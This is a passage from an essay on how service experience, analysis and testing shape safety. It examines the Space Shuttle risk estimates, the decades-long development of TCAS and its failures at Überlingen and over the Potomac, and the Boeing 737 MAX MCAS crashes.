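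Jones thinks the fear of failure helped Apollo, because it made engineers design cautiously and pay attention to every detail. On this view, a pessimistic estimate can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Jones argues that NASA's mistake was to abandon the analysis, which left it without a realistic idea of the risk when it designed its next crewed spacecraft, the Space Shuttle.

The Shuttle carried its crew beside the rockets instead of above them, relied on fragile tiles for protection from the heat of reentry, and had no launch escape system. Managers put the chance of a fatal accident at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, killed everyone aboard, a rate of about one in 68.

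The managers' figure had no statistical basis. In an appendix to the report of the Rogers Commission (1986), which investigated the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that establishing such a low failure rate would take an inordinate number of tests. Establishing it at 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 flights without an accident. The Shuttle had made 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last launch, enough to support a reliability of 88 percent at the same confidence.

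Jones is right that the Shuttle's managers badly misjudged its risk, but more analysis might not have saved it. One of the risk studies NASA commissioned before 1986 found that solid-fuel rocket boosters had failed on about one launch in 40. Jones describes how managers rejected that figure and used "engineering judgment" to replace it with one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. Jones also acknowledges that the Shuttle had weak political support and that NASA had to promise cheap, frequent flights to keep it alive. That pressure could have produced the same design even if NASA had never stopped its risk analysis.

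The Shuttle also had far more flight experience than Apollo, but for years NASA made poor use of it. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight data to estimate, in hindsight, the risk at each stage of the program. They found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents, when the main dangers had become obvious. Over the whole program, it fell by almost a factor of ten, or nearly one nine in 30 years.

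NASA had evidence of the problem that destroyed *Challenger* long before the accident. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, but NASA classified this as an acceptable risk, gave the redesign low priority and kept flying. Apollo's engineers, by contrast, had to explain a harmless temperature swing before the next launch.

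## TCAS: an aircraft collision alarm that took decades

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to hit theirs. The airline industry began a serious search for such an alarm after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. The first commercial TCAS units flew 34 years later, in 1990. By comparison, NASA landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's speech. Most of the TCAS delay had causes other than flight testing, so the 34 years aren't strong evidence that money can't replace time in service.

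### How the alarm works

TCAS relies on transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft to air traffic controllers. It sends out a signal once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply, usually giving their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time its reply takes to arrive, and estimates its direction with a special antenna. Successive replies show how fast the aircraft is approaching. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives tau, the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest:

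tau = distance / closing speed

Two jets that are ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have about 40 seconds left.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes two levels of warning. First, a recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb," 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. TCAS never advises a turn, because its estimate of the other aircraft's direction is too rough to show whether left or right is safer.

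TCAS projects both a climb and a descent and picks the one that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft. The calculation assumes that the other aircraft keeps going as it is, and that the pilot responds within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the alarm sounds 25 seconds before a collision, a pilot in level flight who responds this way will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by the time the aircraft would have collided. A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond will have moved only about 340 feet.

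If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its advisory and the other changes its advisory.

### Why it took 34 years

For the first 15 years, the airlines and equipment makers did most of the work. In *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1989) dates the FAA's own development work from 1971. The FAA spent the next four years evaluating three industry systems, which could detect only aircraft carrying matching equipment. In 1975 David Israel, one of the FAA's chief researchers, reported that none of the three had worked as delivered.

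The alternative was to use the transponders that many aircraft already carried, but engineers had standardized their signals just after the Second World War for radar on the ground. In the air, receivers also picked up echoes from the land or sea, and replies from different aircraft overlapped. The receiver could handle one or two overlapping replies, but Harman (1989) calculates in *TCAS* that over Los Angeles, a reply from an aircraft five nautical miles away would overlap with 11 others on average.

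Engineers reduced the overlap with a technique called whisper-shout. TCAS first sends a faint signal, which only some transponders detect, then repeats it at higher and higher power while silencing those that have already replied. The replies therefore arrive in small groups. Early versions used four power levels and later ones used 24.

This work required test flights, but only by a few research aircraft. From 1975, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory flew pairs of aircraft over ocean, cities, mountains, deserts and frozen lakes to measure the echoes. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, the laboratory's engineers flew the same paths to see whether the new equipment would have detected the danger. The equipment tracked the light aircraft for more than two minutes before the point of collision.

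Some of the technical delay was avoidable. In June 1979 the FAA told Congress that tracking aircraft through their transponders wasn't feasible. Welch, who led Lincoln Laboratory's work on TCAS, traces this in *Looking Back* (2008) to flight trials that failed because the part controlling the signal's power was unstable. In 1980 a colleague worked with a supplier to build a better one. Welch's account flatters his own laboratory, but it suggests that more engineers could have saved time.

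Money was also short. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986), an airline association official complained that the government was holding back money in its aviation trust fund to offset other spending. Members of Congress blamed the FAA for not pushing the system and the industry for not wanting to pay. Equipping about 3,000 airliners would cost more than $300 million.

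People also disagreed about what to build. Israel had thought Honeywell's system, the best of the three, could be highly effective by 1983 or 1984, but recommended using existing transponders instead. James Pope, another FAA official, accused the agency of sacrificing the better system to suit its own research plans. The Department of Transportation investigated and found no misconduct. Honeywell's system might not have protected passengers any sooner, since by the FAA's estimate 190,000 aircraft would have needed it, at a cost of $600 million. The pilots' union wanted the FAA to skip TCAS and develop a more advanced version that could also advise turns.

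From 1981 to 1986, the FAA planned to let airlines choose whether to install TCAS. It abandoned that policy after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in August 1986, killing 82 people. Congress made TCAS compulsory the following year. These causes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 34 years each one accounts for. But the FAA's late start, the shortage of money and the voluntary policy had little to do with any need for flying hours.

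### The airline trials

Airlines tested TCAS on scheduled flights before Congress's deadline for installing it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes four trials:

| Airline | Aircraft | Dates | How crews could use TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont | Two Boeing 727s | November 1981 to March 1982 | Not at all, because the equipment only recorded data |
| Piedmont | One Boeing 727 | March 1987 to January 1988 | Only in good visibility |
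| United | One Boeing 737 and one DC-8 | January to July 1988 | In all normal operations |
| Northwest | Two MD-80s | From October 1988 | In all normal operations |

By July 1988 the first three trials had accumulated at most 35 aircraft-months, about the same as one airliner flying for three years. The trials were spread over almost seven years, with a five-year gap after the first. A dozen aircraft could have done the same flying in three months. Part of the gap went to work that had to be done in order, because engineers had to agree on a standard, first published in 1983, and then build new equipment to meet it.

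Piedmont's pilots found TCAS helpful for spotting other aircraft, but it gave more alerts than expected. United concluded that it substantially improved safety and asked for changes to prevent unnecessary advisories. Engineers had found a more serious fault before United's trial began. If the other aircraft changed its path after an advisory, TCAS could mark the advisory invalid and leave the crew without guidance. The engineers revised the software so it could calculate another maneuver.

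### Equipping part of the fleet first

J. Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA when it chose TCAS in 1981, had promised to crawl, walk, jog and then run. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the Piedmont trials to crawling and the United and Northwest trials to walking. It warned that Congress's schedule went almost straight from walking to running, because every large airliner would need TCAS within a short time. In the worst case, airlines would equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault that required major changes.

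The study recommended equipping 15 to 30 percent of the fleet, or about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, during 1990 and monitoring the results. Computer models could predict the number of alerts and the amount of radio interference, but not whether pilots would become complacent, controllers would have more work, or pilots would maneuver without waiting for an advisory. The study concluded that these questions "cannot be resolved until TCAS is implemented widely."

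Hundreds of aircraft had to carry TCAS before anyone could learn much about how two units and two crews behaved together, because equipped aircraft would otherwise rarely meet. Those percentages imply a fleet of about 4,000. If airliners met at random, a trial with two equipped aircraft would put TCAS on both sides of only one encounter in eight million. With 15 percent of the fleet equipped, both aircraft would have TCAS in about 2 percent of encounters, and with 30 percent equipped, in about 9 percent.

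This is the best evidence from the development of TCAS that nothing can replace service. But according to the study, hundreds of aircraft could provide a reasonable evaluation within about a year, so exposure mattered more than calendar time.

The act became law on December 30, 1987. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it allowed 18 months for approval of TCAS and another 30 for installation, which put the original deadline at December 30, 1991. Harman correctly gives the end of 1991, while Kuchar and Drumm mistakenly give the end of 1992. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1993, so airlines had about three years after the first commercial units flew. Monitoring during the 1990s led to a series of changes and eventually to version 7, which became the international standard in 2003.

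### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet operated by DHL and a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS. Errors and equipment problems at the air traffic control center had let them get too close. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued a climb command to the Russian crew and a descend command to the DHL crew.

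The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then told the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

TCAS could reverse its advice if an encounter was getting worse. A reversal would have told the Russian crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the DHL crew to climb. But a mistaken reversal can cause a collision, so version 7 allowed one only if four conditions held:

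- The aircraft with the lower identification number started the reversal.
- The current advisory would leave too little separation.
- The reversed advisory would leave enough.
- The aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Russian aircraft had the lower number. Its TCAS calculated the separation as if the crew were obeying the advisory to climb, so until the last few seconds it predicted that the two aircraft would miss each other. If the DHL aircraft had had the lower number, its TCAS would have detected the danger. Kuchar and Drumm think the aircraft would probably still have collided, because they stayed within 100 vertical feet of each other and the last condition would have blocked a reversal.

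Both weaknesses were in the design from the start, and simulating a crew that disobeyed TCAS could have exposed them. But the simulation would have been worth running only if someone thought crews were likely to disobey.

### What monitoring found

After the Überlingen accident, researchers looked for similar cases in Europe and confirmed ten, including that one. In each, one crew flew against its advisory, TCAS didn't reverse its advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, estimated from the number of hours examined that the situation arose more than 50 times a year and would cause a collision in Europe about once every four years.

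Lincoln Laboratory later calculated that without TCAS, there would be a collision over Europe about once every three years. If both estimates were right, this one fault was canceling most of the benefit of TCAS. The comparison is rough because the estimates came from different methods.

Lincoln Laboratory also recorded 1,725 TCAS advisories in about 200,000 flight hours around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, or one every 116 hours. When TCAS told pilots to climb, only 13 percent responded as quickly and strongly as its calculations assumed. Another 63 percent went the right way but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent went the opposite way. Some of those who disobeyed had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they were safe. But if the other crew then maneuvered in the same direction, the two aircraft could end up in a vertical chase like the one at Überlingen.

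If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the Boston recordings covered more than 20 times as much flying as the three completed trials of the 1980s. At Boston's alert rate, pilots in those trials would have seen perhaps 50 advisories. That would be enough to notice that many pilots disobeyed, although pilots who know they are in a trial may behave differently. It would be far too few to show how TCAS handled disobedience when two equipped aircraft came close to each other. Even the Boston program, which had been looking for reversal failures since mid-2004, found only two. In one, in April 2005, an aircraft with TCAS passed within 100 feet vertically and a third of a nautical mile horizontally of one without it.

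### Testing the repair

Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed two changes. First, TCAS would check whether its own aircraft was following the advisory and, if it wasn't, base its prediction on the actual vertical speed. Second, the 100-foot condition would be dropped. Together, these changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower number.

Waiting for collisions to show whether the repair worked would have taken decades, so Lincoln Laboratory used simulation. Its researchers took thousands of hours of radar recordings, picked out the close encounters, and measured how often different speeds, angles and vertical movements occurred. A computer used these frequencies to generate random encounters, then ran each one with the TCAS software that aircraft carried and again with the proposed version. The researchers could also have the simulated pilots respond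 slowly, ignore the advisory or do the opposite. Simulating a million encounters took about three and a half hours.

In encounters where one crew disobeyed and the repair made a difference, the repair increased the vertical separation 92 percent of the time. It prevented a near collision in 22 percent of these encounters and caused one in 2 percent. A near collision here means a pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

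The simulations also showed how much TCAS depends on pilots. If both crews followed its instructions, it reduced the risk of a near collision about 50-fold. If one crew didn't respond, it reduced the risk only about fourfold. By these figures, the overall risk would double if one crew failed to respond in a tenth of encounters.

These tests, like the simulated traffic used to test self-driving cars, depended on field data to be realistic. The Boston recordings showed which kinds of pilot behavior were common enough to worry about. A simulation in 1985 could have included a pilot who disobeyed the alarm, but its designers would have had to guess how often that happened.

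The study of the repair ended in 2006, four years after the Überlingen accident. In 2007 Kuchar and Drumm thought the FAA might order airlines to install it within a year. Engineers included it in version 7.1 and published the standard in 2008. European regulators required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 but gave existing aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident. The international deadline was January 2017. Finding and testing the repair took about four of those 13 years, and most of the rest went to writing standards, making rules and updating aircraft. Governments could probably have shortened those later steps by setting an earlier deadline or paying for the updates.

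### The replacement that nobody installed

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses probabilities instead of fixed rules to decide when to warn pilots. It also uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions from satellite navigation (ADS-B Out) and receive those of other aircraft (ADS-B In). FAA simulations suggest that the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, would improve safety by 20 percent while giving 65 percent fewer alerts.

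Work on the standard for ACAS Xa began in 2013 and finished in 2018. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that no airline was using ACAS Xa. European regulators didn't accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus wouldn't install equipment that they couldn't certify for European airspace. No US rule requires airlines to switch. ACAS Xa accumulated no service experience in the seven years after 2018, so those years did little to make it more reliable.

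On January 29, 2025, a regional jet operated for American Airlines was descending toward Reagan National Airport, near Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS warned its crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but issued no command to climb or descend. It was designed not to issue those commands below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was already under 500 feet. Airlines train pilots not to maneuver on a traffic warning alone.

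Engineers had set that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger false alarms in aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes many of those alarms preventable. TCAS worked as intended, but nobody had updated the limit.

NTSB investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limits and would also have given no command. In the simulations, lowering its limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent, and giving the helicopter a draft version of ACAS X for rotorcraft cut it by more than half. An alarm using ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. These results cover only one accident, and a lower limit might cause more false alarms on other flights, so the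 NTSB asked the FAA to study that change before requiring it.

There was plenty of evidence of danger before the accident. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Within ten nautical miles of the airport, TCAS issued about 15 resolution advisories a month. The FAA had access to this information but failed to identify the risk. As with the eroded seals on the Space Shuttle, years of experience didn't help because the organization didn't act on its records.

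### US requirements in late 2026

US rules still require TCAS on large airliners, but not ACAS X or ADS-B In. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue additional ADS-B requirements. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that 47 of the 50 recommendations the NTSB made after the collision remain open.

*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes an agreement that congressional leaders announced on December 7. The agreement would require aircraft that must already broadcast their positions, including military ones, to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The FAA would have to plan how to advance ACAS X, but the agreement sets no date for airlines to install it. Congress had not yet passed the measure when *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (IANS, 2026)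 appeared on December 8. Some operators could get two more years to install systems built into the cockpit.

The Senate and House had passed different bills in December 2025 and April 2026, then spent months negotiating, particularly over military aircraft. The NTSB wrote in its analysis of the House bill that it had supported ADS-B In since 2008. If Congress passes the agreement and the deadline holds, aircraft will have to carry ADS-B In 23 years after the NTSB began supporting it.

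## The Boeing 737 MAX: changing a proven aircraft under competition

The Boeing 737 MAX drew on far more service experience than any Apollo spacecraft. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative. Even so, two of the new aircraft crashed within 22 months of the model's first passenger flight, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated software that earlier 737s didn't have.

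### Why Boeing kept the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing was planning an entirely new airliner, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that it probably wouldn't put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this warning changed Boeing's plans. By the end of August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of the aircraft.

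An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Boeing could also apply to amend the 737's type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design, instead of earning a new one. It then had to show only that the changed parts of the aircraft, and any parts those changes affected, met current rules. Even for those parts, it could ask for an exception if meeting a rule would be impractical.

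Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes. One of its exceptions concerned cockpit warnings. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a system that helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing employees warned that installing one would threaten the MAX's budget, schedule and training plans, and asked for the finance staff's help with "how to structure our cost story." The FAA accepted that installing the system would be impractical.

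Airlines wanted pilots of the 737 NG, the previous generation, to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective." In 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

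### What MCAS did

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose much of their lift. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in three steps:

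1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings met the oncoming air.
2. If this angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the pilot brought the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed it down again.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides between flights. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots used two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer.

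Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high G-force, so the new version no longer required one. This removed a check that could have stopped a faulty angle-of-attack sensor from triggering MCAS by itself.

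Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on the KC-46, its refueling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the controls.

### The ten-second test

Boeing relied on one sensor for MCAS because it expected pilots to recognize an unwanted activation and correct it quickly. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing didn't rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

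In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, although at least four Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew about it. After making MCAS more powerful in 2016, Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

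Boeing's engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make it dangerous. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a pilot on a test flight, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. That month, someone else asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty and was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately.

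The chief project engineer who approved the more powerful version later said he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told them to use the two switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention using the switches.

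The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people aboard. The two pilots had more than 9,300 hours on 737s between them, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. One sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on March 13.

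The committee's figures imply that Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by the first crash. If the fleet grew steadily and each aircraft flew four times a day, the fleet made roughly 260,000 flights before the first crash and 400,000 before the second. Two crashes in 400,000 flights is a rate of about five per million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from nine countries and the European Union, gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX's rate was about 12 to 15 times that average. Even if the fleet had flown twice as much as estimated, its rate would have been at least six times the average.

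One crash was weak statistical evidence against the MAX. An airliner with an average safety record would have about a 9 percent chance of at least one fatal crash in its first 260,000 flights, but about a 1 percent chance of two or more in its first 400,000. A regulator would therefore not have had convincing statistical evidence until the second crash.

But investigators soon identified MCAS as a major factor, so the FAA didn't have to rely on the crash rate. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

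Even that alarming estimate was probably far too optimistic. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX when the FAA certified it. If that many aircraft each flew four times a day for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per ten million flights. The second crash came only about 150,000 flights after the first.

### What the investigations found

The House committee concluded that cost and schedule pressure had undermined safety. Managers on the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from electronics testing and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of simulator work and flight test support. Together these hours equal about six or seven years of work for one person, a tiny part of a $3 billion program. Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

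The investigation also found problems with delegated oversight, in which the FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check its designs on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure," and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

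In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their notes that presenting it as new could mean "greater certification and training impact." A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA approved the plan. Hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the new version. The committee couldn't establish whether anyone had coordinated the managers' approval with the request to the FAA.

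The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found undue pressure on Boeing's authorized employees and thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The review took no position on whether delegation was a good idea in general.

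In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general also blamed the FAA's procedures. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

Indonesia's accident investigators concentrated on the design and the manuals. They found that relying on one sensor left the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure, and that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, which acts more slowly. They also rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic offered as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. Poor maintenance may therefore have contributed to the first crash, but a safe design has to tolerate a faulty sensor.

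Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators and customers as new, and that FAA staff had watched the more powerful version during test flights. It also said no rule had required it to share the documents that mentioned the ten-second test. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and a draft FAA review completed between the crashes found no violations. Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021) reports that the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on some of them.

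Boeing may have largely followed the rules, but that is a poor defense of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for approving changes to an existing design. It found that this process worked for separate changes but didn't properly address their combined effects or how pilots would cope with them.

### Did the old 737's record hide the danger?

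One explanation for the crashes is that people trusted a new function because the rest of the aircraft had a good record. Apollo's managers treated even a simple change as a reason to test again, but the rules for the MAX let Boeing leave alone any part that a change didn't seem to affect.

The angle sensors are a good example of how this can fail. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged such sensors on American aircraft. On earlier 737s, which had no MCAS, a bad sensor could set off false warnings but couldn't make the software push the nose down. The sensors' long record on those aircraft was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a failure would be on the MAX. But it did show that they failed fairly often, which should have made Boeing more cautious about relying on a single sensor.

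Another explanation is that Boeing had already found the danger and didn't act on it. It had the result of the ten-second test almost six years before the first crash. Its engineers had asked about a failed sensor and repeated activations, and every MAX already carried a second sensor. Boeing also wasn't short of money. According to research cited by the House committee, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019.

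This second explanation is stronger. Ordinary test flying would have been very unlikely to reveal the fault. If MCAS caused two crashes in 400,000 flights, a program of 1,000 flights would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of encountering the same failure. Engineers could find it much faster by assuming that a sensor had failed and testing a pilot's response in a simulator, which is roughly what Boeing did in 2012. An independent reviewer who had seen that result and known that MCAS used one sensor could have demanded a second.

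Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and engineers on any large program raise many concerns that turn out to be harmless. A single slow response in a simulator doesn't show how most pilots would behave. That uncertainty was a reason to run more simulator tests, which would have taken weeks or months rather than years.

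The two explanations also work together. Calling MCAS an addition to speed trim made it look like part of the proven 737, so outsiders had less reason to examine it. According to the international review, quoted by the House committee, FAA specialists would probably have asked for a separate paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it. The FAA produced 88 such papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

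### What competition did

Competition gave Boeing good reasons to develop the MAX quickly and cheaply. Having MCAS use a second sensor would have cost little, since the sensor was already on the aircraft, but telling the FAA and pilots more about MCAS might have led to simulator training. That would have cost Boeing up to $400 million at Southwest alone and weakened one of the MAX's main selling points against the A320neo, so competition also gave Boeing a reason to be less candid.

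Yet competition alone doesn't explain the crashes. Airbus faced the same pressure and also put new engines on an old design, but the A320neo had no comparable pair of accidents. Boeing had made similar mistakes on the 787, a completely new aircraft. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and American accident investigators later found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA.

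Several current and former employees told the committee that Boeing gradually came to put schedules and costs ahead of engineering after it merged with another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. These witnesses chose to contact the committee, so they may not be typical. Still, Boeing's experience with the 787 suggests that some of its problems began before the race to build the MAX.

### Accident rates across four generations

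The safety record of the earlier 737s supports Downer's argument that manufacturers make airliners safer by changing them slowly and learning from service. In Boeing's accident statistics, the original 737s had very roughly one fatal crash per million flights, the second generation one per four million, and the third (the NG) one per ten million. The MAX had about one per 200,000 flights before the grounding.

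Some of the improvement before the MAX came from better pilot training, better air traffic control and new alarms such as TCAS, rather than from the 737's own design. A new model's first two years are also a small sample to compare with decades of flying. But the NG flew for almost eight years before its first fatal accident, so early crashes are not inevitable for a new generation of 737.

Inherited experience therefore seems valuable but easy to misuse. Most of the MAX benefited from what Boeing had learned on earlier 737s. The trouble in both crashes came from a function with no service record on any airliner, and neither crash began with a failure of the wings or engines.

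### What the failure cost

By January 2020, with the aircraft still grounded, Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. That is more than twice the $7 billion that re-engining the 737 was supposed to save compared with developing a new aircraft, and almost 50 times the most the Southwest clause could have cost.

The MAX took 20 months to return to service. People at first expected a quick, simple software repair, but the work took longer, partly because engineers kept finding other safety problems. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it reversed its position on simulator training. Airlines also had to reroute some of the wiring to the stabilizer, test the angle sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again.

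The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which raised doubts about the company's candor even during retesting.

The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, have taken much longer to reach airlines. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*). It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, and the Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first one in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*).

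The MAX 10 is the first airliner to meet all the requirements of a law Congress passed in 2020 calling for more thorough safety assessments and more attention to how pilots behave. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's certification testing included almost 1,000 flights, totaling over 2,000 hours, and another 1,000 hours of ground tests. That is far too little flying to show by itself that fatal crashes will be rare, so regulators still have to rely heavily on analysis and on the record of earlier 737s.

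The MAX 10 also has an improved system for detecting false angle readings. New 737s must have one from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash, to add it to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

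## Self-driving cars: spending, mileage and crash records

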